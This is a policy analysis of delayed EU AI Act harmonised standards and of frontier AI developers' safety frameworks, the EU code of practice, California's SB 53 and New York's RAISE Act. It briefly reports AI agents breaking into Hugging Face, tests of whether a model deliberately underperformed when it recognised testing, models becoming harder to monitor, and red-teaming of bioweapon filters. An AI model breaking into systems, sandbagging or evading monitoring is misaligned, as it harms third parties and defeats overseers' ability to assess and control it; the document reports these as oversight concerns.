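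The standards have been delayed longer than the law. EN 18286 came 14 months after the first deadline, and as of December 2026 the other standards are 19 months late. Under the original timetable, companies would have had 15 months between the delivery of the standards and the start of the rules. To keep that interval under the new dates, the committee needed to deliver all the standards by the beginning of September 2026, but by then it had delivered only one.

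### A shorter route to adoption

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive the drafts for information and final comments.

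Each draft would then go to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect public comments and vote. Normally a second vote, the formal vote, follows. The October measures allow CEN and CENELEC to skip it if the enquiry result is positive. Any comments are then held for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start preparing as soon as the first is published.

This seems to have saved about half a year on EN 18286. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, forecast publication for 31 January 2027. A later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, shows the formal approval stage closing on 11 June 2026, ahead of its 2 December due date, and gives 4 August 2026 as the publication date.

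The faster process under the October measures gives people who comment on drafts less influence. For example, a trade union might respond to the enquiry on the accuracy standard by asking for a compulsory confidence interval around every declared figure. If enough national bodies vote yes, CEN-CENELEC can publish the standard without the interval and the Commission can cite it. Companies would then gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with a known gap. The union's best chance is to persuade national bodies to vote no at the enquiry, because a comment attached to a yes vote does not change the first version.

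CEN-CENELEC calls the measures temporary and says it consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. Much depends on how soon the second versions follow, and no AI Act standard has a second version yet.

### The first presumption concerns management

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft of EN 18286 was open for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the standard's approval to June, as does the catalogue. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. The Commission then took three months to check the standard and cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

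The presumption covers two provisions. Article 17(1) requires a provider to run a documented quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.

If the maker of the hiring tool follows EN 18286, an authority must presume that the company has a proper management system, including written test procedures and a schedule for carrying them out. The authority must also presume that the company prepared its technical file on time, as Article 11(1) requires. But the presumption does not cover the next sentence of that paragraph, which requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, so the company must still defend its recall figure itself.

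In its 2025 request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to make sure that the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, covered Article 11 fully. The cited standard covers only one sentence of the article, about timing, so other drafts will have to cover the rest. Article 11 is one of the Section 2 requirements that determine whether a biometric provider may assess itself, but coverage of that one sentence does not free the provider from using a notified body.

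CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft standard that went to enquiry, equates quality with compliance with the AI Act. It leaves out the customer expectations that count under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Under the draft, a "quality objective" is a measurable goal that the provider sets, so the hiring-tool company could choose 65% recall and another company could choose 85%. The adopted wording may differ.

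The draft takes its definition of validation from the international vocabulary of metrology. The vocabulary's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for human blood serum. By analogy, a recall test that works for applications to office jobs would need a separate check before the company used it for nurses, and the company would have to design that check itself.

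A company that follows EN 18286 has to organise its work on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it gains no presumption that its product meets the Act's requirements for any of them. Much of the publicity for the standard suggests a wider reach. CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard "changes everything", and its notice of the approval lists all four subjects among those the standard addresses.

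EN 18286 also fits poorly with the Commission's checklist for citing standards, under which requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. The draft had separate clauses on competence and resources. The Commission cited the standard anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates how companies organise themselves. The citation is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission would judge an accuracy standard that mostly prescribed processes.

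The Commission has cited no other AI Act standard since. The Parliament's timeline showed one cited standard on 21 October 2026, and *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) still described the others as under development in early December. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in preparation, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, none of which gives a presumption of conformity under the Act.

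### Where the remaining drafts stand

| Draft | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | At enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | At enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | At enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Open for public comment from October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
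| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| Conformity assessment framework | How providers and notified bodies carry out assessments | In development |

Catalogue entries show delays to individual drafts. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging draft was due at enquiry on 12 February 2025 and arrived more than 15 months later. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows an eight-month delay for the cybersecurity draft and lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality management draft reached enquiry only seven weeks late.

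Of the drafts with a date, the accuracy draft is furthest behind. A comment period on an earlier version closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a 2026 version with an issue date of January 2027. It also gives 9 September 2025 as the start of the German project, nine days after the second deadline.

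EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which gives a rough forecast for the accuracy draft. If that draft goes to enquiry in December 2026 or January 2027 and moves at the same speed, the Commission will cite it between mid-November 2027 and mid-January 2028. The accuracy requirements start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, so the makers of those tools would have to finish designing and testing them before they knew whether the standard would be available.

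By the same calculation, the drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 would be cited in April or May 2027, leaving companies about seven months. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and this forecast is probably optimistic because EN 18286 covers management procedures, which national bodies may find easier to agree on than how to measure robustness.

Two dependencies could cause further delay. The risk management draft requires its users to apply the logging draft as well, so it is incomplete until the logging draft is final. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, when the enquiry on accuracy may still be open. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend this one, as it did in 2025.

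None of these drafts covers general-purpose models. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for those models by October 2026.

### Who sets the metric in the drafts

The Commission's request leaves the choice of metric to the provider. For accuracy, it asks for specifications that require providers "to select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. The committee could satisfy this without naming any metric or pass mark. The request calls for specific metrics and defined levels only "where justified", for certain kinds of system. An overview by JTC 21's secretariat listed computer vision among the subjects with their own standards but contained nothing on recruitment.

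The request's definition of accuracy would help an authority in a dispute with the maker of the hiring tool. The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is one of several possible metrics. A company that reported 91% statistical accuracy and nothing else would therefore struggle to argue that the figure settles whether its tool is accurate.

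The request's preamble describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", which suits a standard that sets a required result, but its annex also accepts process-based and methodology-based specifications. The drafts so far follow the annex.

The scope clause of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of EN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one hiring-tool company lets its product wrongly reject up to 20% of qualified applicants and a competitor allows up to 35%. Both can conform to the standard if they follow the prescribed process and record their evidence. The draft has an annex on setting such criteria where fundamental rights are at stake and another on the evidence behind them, but both are informative, so providers need not follow them.

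The draft also has a chapter on testing that covers the test plan, tests under real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. It takes its basic definitions from an international series on software testing. According to a note to the definition of a test report, the report "may contain statistical analysis", but the definition does not require the maker to calculate how far off its recall figure could be.

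According to its catalogue summary, the cybersecurity draft supplies objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a given aim. This brings it closer to a measurement standard, because a second assessor could apply the same criteria and compare results. The accuracy draft looks more general. The Serbian catalogue describes its requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning that they apply across sectors, so the draft is unlikely to set a minimum recall for hiring tools.

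Napolitano expects the bias draft to shape what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act, and warns that limited transparency and oversight give companies considerable power over that definition. Two cases about job adverts on Facebook show that authorities can act without such a standard. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way, and the French equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025. Both relied on discrimination law, and both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts. A standard that lets providers choose the test would not produce this kind of independent evidence.

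If the final accuracy standard resembles the risk draft, the Commission will have to decide whether it satisfies the rule in the Commission's checklist that a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that tells the provider to select and justify a metric satisfies this rule only if it also explains what counts as an adequate justification. The February 2025 review already criticised the drafts' level of detail, so the Commission is aware of the problem.

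### Why the work is late

The secretariat offered three explanations in its September 2025 slides: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never written a standard. The secretariat also asked national standards bodies to make sure their comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some earlier comments fell short.

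The scale of the work supports the first explanation. The request covers ten subjects, and each standard must be consistent with the others and with the product laws for machinery, medical devices and other goods. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt international documents. The Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management requirement, and the 2025 request rules out international standards that are incompatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

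Consensus is slow partly because many countries are involved. Experts from more than 20 countries take part in drafting, and the national bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, belong to CEN and CENELEC. An expert who objects to a clause can delay a working group for months. The October 2025 measures addressed this by giving the most delayed drafts to a small group.

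The science of testing AI is also immature. The Commission requested standards that reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, and which need not include research that is still experimental. Many methods for testing robustness are still experimental, so the committee has little settled practice to write down. The order of the drafts fits this explanation. Quality management, which needs no measurement science, went to enquiry first, in October 2025. Risk management, logging and cybersecurity followed in May 2026 and bias in October 2026, and accuracy and robustness are last. The late start of the German project on accuracy suggests that planning also contributed to the delay.

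The European Commission bears some of the responsibility for the delay. It issued its first request before the law was final, and it completed its full review of the drafts only two months before the first deadline. Its officials follow the work closely, and it argues that this catches faults early that would otherwise lead to a refusal at the end. It says such refusals were common when it relied on outside consultants to check standards. That seems plausible, and EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption, which is a good result. But these explanations come from the organisations in charge, and none of them has published figures on how much delay each cause added.

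### Who takes part

Unequal participation may also slow the work, and it certainly affects what the standards contain. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests beyond industry, and all of them follow the committee:

- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
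- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group.
- ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads a task group on inclusiveness.
- ECOS, for environmental groups, mostly monitors the work.

Other civil society groups take part, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts.

For all their standards work, not only AI, the EU gives the four organisations an average of €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. According to the European Commission, they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way the standards bodies are run, and a lack of skills in standardisation. A large company can assign an engineer to a working group for three years, while a trade union with a few specialists to cover every industry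 in Europe has to choose which meetings to attend.

The committee's membership is hard to establish. The task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and in the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, argues that industry dominates JTC 21 and that large technology companies are over-represented.

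Both could be right, because the "independents" may include consultants who work for technology firms, and a count of people does not show who writes the text. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from the meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

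Outsiders can follow some of the work through ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reached its eleventh edition in November 2025. CEN-CENELEC said the newsletter had about 500 subscribers.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first raised its concerns with the European Commission in December 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission described transparency as a key principle of the standards organisations and pointed to the code of conduct. The committee shares its minutes and participant list with its members, but the Commission said that data protection and copyright prevented wider release.

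In July 2025 the campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public therefore has a right to know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

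The Commission rejected most of this in its reply to the inquiry. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the Court's ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Finally, it said the rules for expert groups would require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and have the technical knowledge the committee needs.

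The last argument is strong against a ban on conflicts of interest but much weaker against disclosure. A company's engineer could stay in the working group while the public knew who paid the engineer's salary. The Commission's only answer to the demand for disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Its claim that it does not hold the documents is also rather formalistic. It told the campaign group that it does not receive agendas and minutes directly, but five officials from the responsible unit have access to JTC 21's folders on the online platform.

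In a May 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet the Commission to discuss the matter further.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, carried out a meaningful review before approving a standard, and was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed the importance of transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later, she publicly called on the Commission to be more transparent in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for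 AI* (2026).

An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN-CENELEC, a private organisation with its own rules. The Commission has some influence because it writes the requests for standards, pays part of the costs and decides whether to cite the finished standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that it has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. Parliament and the Council could write disclosure duties into that law, though the committee will probably have settled the text of the accuracy standard before any such duty applies.

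## What frontier developers' safety frameworks measure

The European standards committee is not drafting anything on general-purpose models, so developers of the most capable ones write their own rules for testing them. They publish these rules in a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies.

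### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, published 17 April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is the company's own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets California law and the EU code of practice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company appears not to have published a replacement since.

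All three companies follow the same basic plan. Each describes a level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous and tests every important new model against it. A model below that level can go on sale, but one that reaches it first needs safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

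Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe their thresholds for biological weapons in words. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches OpenAI's Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Google's critical level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

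These definitions differ more than they seem to. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate produce a known toxin that could kill sixty people. The model would probably reach OpenAI's Tier 2, which requires only a known threat. Google might place it at a lower "tracked" level, which covers significant but not severe harm. Anthropic could reasonably argue that sixty deaths fall short of catastrophic damage.

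None of the three gives a number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI's threshold might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people with some biology training tried, ten would succeed at the 0.01% level.

Anthropic does not name its tests in advance because it says it cannot yet be highly specific about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It reports them in the system card published with each model. The *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 system card* (2025) describes about ten biology tests, including virology tasks, knowledge questions, an exercise in evading the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Anthropic also ran a trial in which participants drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored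 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic chose the task and the ratio between the two scores that would cause concern. It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it under stricter safeguards.

OpenAI first runs automated tests as proxies for the real danger, and sets in advance the score at which a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out the danger. Because a high score does not establish it, OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

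Google uses "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets Google change the threshold after seeing the score. The maker of the hiring tool, by contrast, must set its threshold before the test.

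Google's recent reports contain more than its framework requires. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes tests built around scenarios in which the model could plausibly help an attacker cause harm at a severe scale. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers both the critical and the tracked level for these weapons and includes independent external testing. It also examines whether the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

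Company staff run most of these tests, and two of the three companies reorganised those staff in 2026. Google decided to move 90 risk assessors, including those who work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, from DeepMind to its public policy and government relations division, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

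Company executives also judge the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of Anthropic's investors, learn of it afterwards. They have to approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify.

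| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that lets novices create known threats | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Tests | Chosen for each model | Automated proxy tests with preset scores, then expert red-teaming and other evidence | Early warning tests with alert thresholds |
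| Who runs them | Staff, with outside parties "as appropriate" | Staff; the company "may" ask outside experts | Staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed internal body |
| What counts as passing | Safeguards at least as strong as today's, and a published case that the benefits justify the risks | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" | Model below the threshold, or remaining risk judged acceptable |

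All three companies' frameworks loosely define the property being tested. Unlike a measurement standard, they do not specify the metric, test data, procedure or uncertainty, which change from one model to the next. A second laboratory could not use any of the frameworks to test a model and determine whether it had passed.

Still, companies do sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them, as with Claude Opus 4. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its policy. After further tests, it confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and applied stronger safeguards to the release. OpenAI's framework was vague enough to have allowed a more convenient conclusion.

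### What outside reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) is the most detailed scored review I know of. It does not appear in official documents, but regulators could use it. The review, from the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

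Nearly all the companies lacked a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way of looking for unknown risks. Without a numerical limit on risk, a biology threshold can mean ten people or 100,000.

The percentages need some caution because the reviewers chose the criteria and weights, and they graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They also graded versions from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. METR gives no grades in its comparison, which avoids the problem of weights. It looks for elements the policies share, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment, but a shared element can still be weak in all twelve policies.

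### Looser conditions, more reporting

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, and its changelog is the best record of how a safety framework changes. The first version, from September 2023, was the most specific about testing. It required the company to test at every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every three months, use 1% of the training compute to draw out a model's abilities, keep a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold, and have its board approve the evaluations beforehand. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

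In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of where it had fallen short in its first year under its safety framework, still available from Anthropic (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one domain could not establish the sixfold buffer. The new version of the framework extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the 1% figure and the buffer. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that the science could not support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but in two of these cases Anthropic missed its own rule and then relaxed it, and nobody outside the company had a say.

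Anthropic's 2025 revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy tightened it in one respect and loosened it in another. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that help moderately resourced states develop weapons. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement to protect the company's stronger models against theft by sophisticated insiders. That change came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard.

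The biggest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model past a threshold only if it had put the required safeguards in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", because if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, but neither condition seems likely to be met soon.

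Anthropic tightened its reporting in the same rewrite. It now publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. In one goal, it promised to build an automated system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for rewards in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison gives the test a clear reference point, which most framework tests lack, but Anthropic both designed the comparison and judged the result.

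Outside review is also more formal than before. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and the company asks them to comment in public within 30 days. But the policy requires such a review only when a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Trust asks for it, so crossing the biology threshold alone would not trigger one. Once a year a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures led to the right answer.

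In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its low and medium risk levels, keeping only high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped outsiders see how far a model had progressed. He was also unconvinced by OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion, which was that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The same revision allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Similarly, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that other public models are equally capable and less protected. All three companies therefore let a competitor's weak safeguards count, to some degree, in favour of releasing their own model.

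Google has mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision defined the critical levels more sharply and explained more fully how it assesses risk. Version 3.1 added the lower tracked levels and raised the recommended security against theft. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that both changes make the framework stricter, and the framework's text supports that. However, the new security standard is a recommendation to the whole field, and Google can instead judge that its existing security is adequate.

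### The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code

The EU code of practice requires signatories to adopt the frameworks' basic design. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

Commitment 1 of the code commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR (2025), in an annotated model framework, quotes the code's definition of that term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". In the Commission's request for the high-risk standards, the same term means accepted good practice. Frontier developers are therefore supposed to use methods that the standards committee would consider too new to include in a standard.

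The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each risk, the developer runs model evaluations, which can be question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. The evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and testers must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a real attacker would. These rules are useful for ensuring quality, but they don't specify which tests to run.

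The signatory also decides how much risk is acceptable. It normally defines risk tiers by model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin and explains why a model in a given tier is safe enough to sell. If tiers do not suit a risk, it may use another criterion if it justifies doing so.

Two signatories can treat the same risk very differently under these rules, as they do with harmful manipulation. Google has defined a critical level for it, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI has set no tier, and argues that monitoring after release deals with the problem better than tests before it. Both positions are defensible, but a regulator could not compare the two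 companies' models on this risk. The code did at least make OpenAI consider the subject again, after the company had dropped persuasion from its own policy a year earlier.

Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff. A company is excused if it has searched early, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

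To use the second exception, the company picks a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment and whose risks it found acceptable. The company then has to show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and that it knows of no change in the design or safeguards that would raise the risk. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that a model that qualifies also doesn't need its safety report updated every six months.

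The rule is sensible for minor updates, since repeating a trial with human volunteers for each one would be wasteful, but it gives a lot of weight to cheap tests. Suppose the old model answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly and the new one 61%. The company may conclude that the new model is no more dangerous, even if it is much better at guiding someone through a laboratory procedure that the questions do not cover. The third condition should catch this, but only if the company has looked for such improvements.

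The code's rules on responsibility inside the company are more precise than its rules on tests, and are effectively a process standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8, identifies four roles that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission could therefore ask about the move of Google's assessors and the dispute over OpenAI's team.

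### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect their model weights. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

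The legislature prescribed the topics a framework must cover but left the content to the developer. A developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The developer may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

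A law like this punishes broken promises, so it gives companies a reason to promise less. The companies' documents are consistent with that concern. OpenAI describes its governance framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps practices that go further in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The separation may have an innocent explanation, since the laws and the companies define catastrophic risk differently. But it means the attorney general's strongest case would rest on the document that promises less.

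New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Lawmakers passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor agreed to dropped that prohibition, the only clause that would have required a court to decide whether a model was safe enough. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator. The office could in time develop the expertise to question a company's tests.

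The table compares these documents with a harmonised standard.

| | Author | Public access | Metric | Threshold | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committee experts; national bodies vote and the Commission checks | Usually for sale; the EU's top court has held that the public interest justifies disclosure | Can be fixed, though the AI drafts leave it to the provider | Can be fixed, with the same reservation | New draft, public comment, vote and citation |
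| Company framework | The company | Free online | The company, model by model | The company, in words | The company, at any time |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts convened by the AI Office | Code free online; full company frameworks go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary | The signatory, under quality rules | The signatory, with a justification | AI Office for the code, signatory for its framework |
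| SB 53 | State legislature for the duties, company for the content | Company publishes its framework, with some redactions | The company | The company | Company, with a public justification within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | Same division as in California | Company publishes its framework | The company | The company | Company, with publication of material changes |

The frameworks are more accessible to the public than the standards. Anyone can read Anthropic's policy and its changelog without paying, whereas a member of the public cannot easily trace how the wording of EN 18286 was chosen. Companies have much more control over the other four points under their own frameworks than under the standards, although the gap is smaller for metrics and thresholds, which the European drafts also leave to the provider.

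### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By late November, its publicly known actions were requests for information. The news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had sent additional questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

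According to a Commission spokesperson, the questions cover how many incidents there were, which of them affected the EU, and how the two companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission is also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about changed practices could lead the Commission to examine the frameworks themselves, because an incident that a company failed to foresee is evidence against its risk assessment. But as far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet challenged a company's choice of test, run its own evaluation of a model or imposed a fine under these rules.

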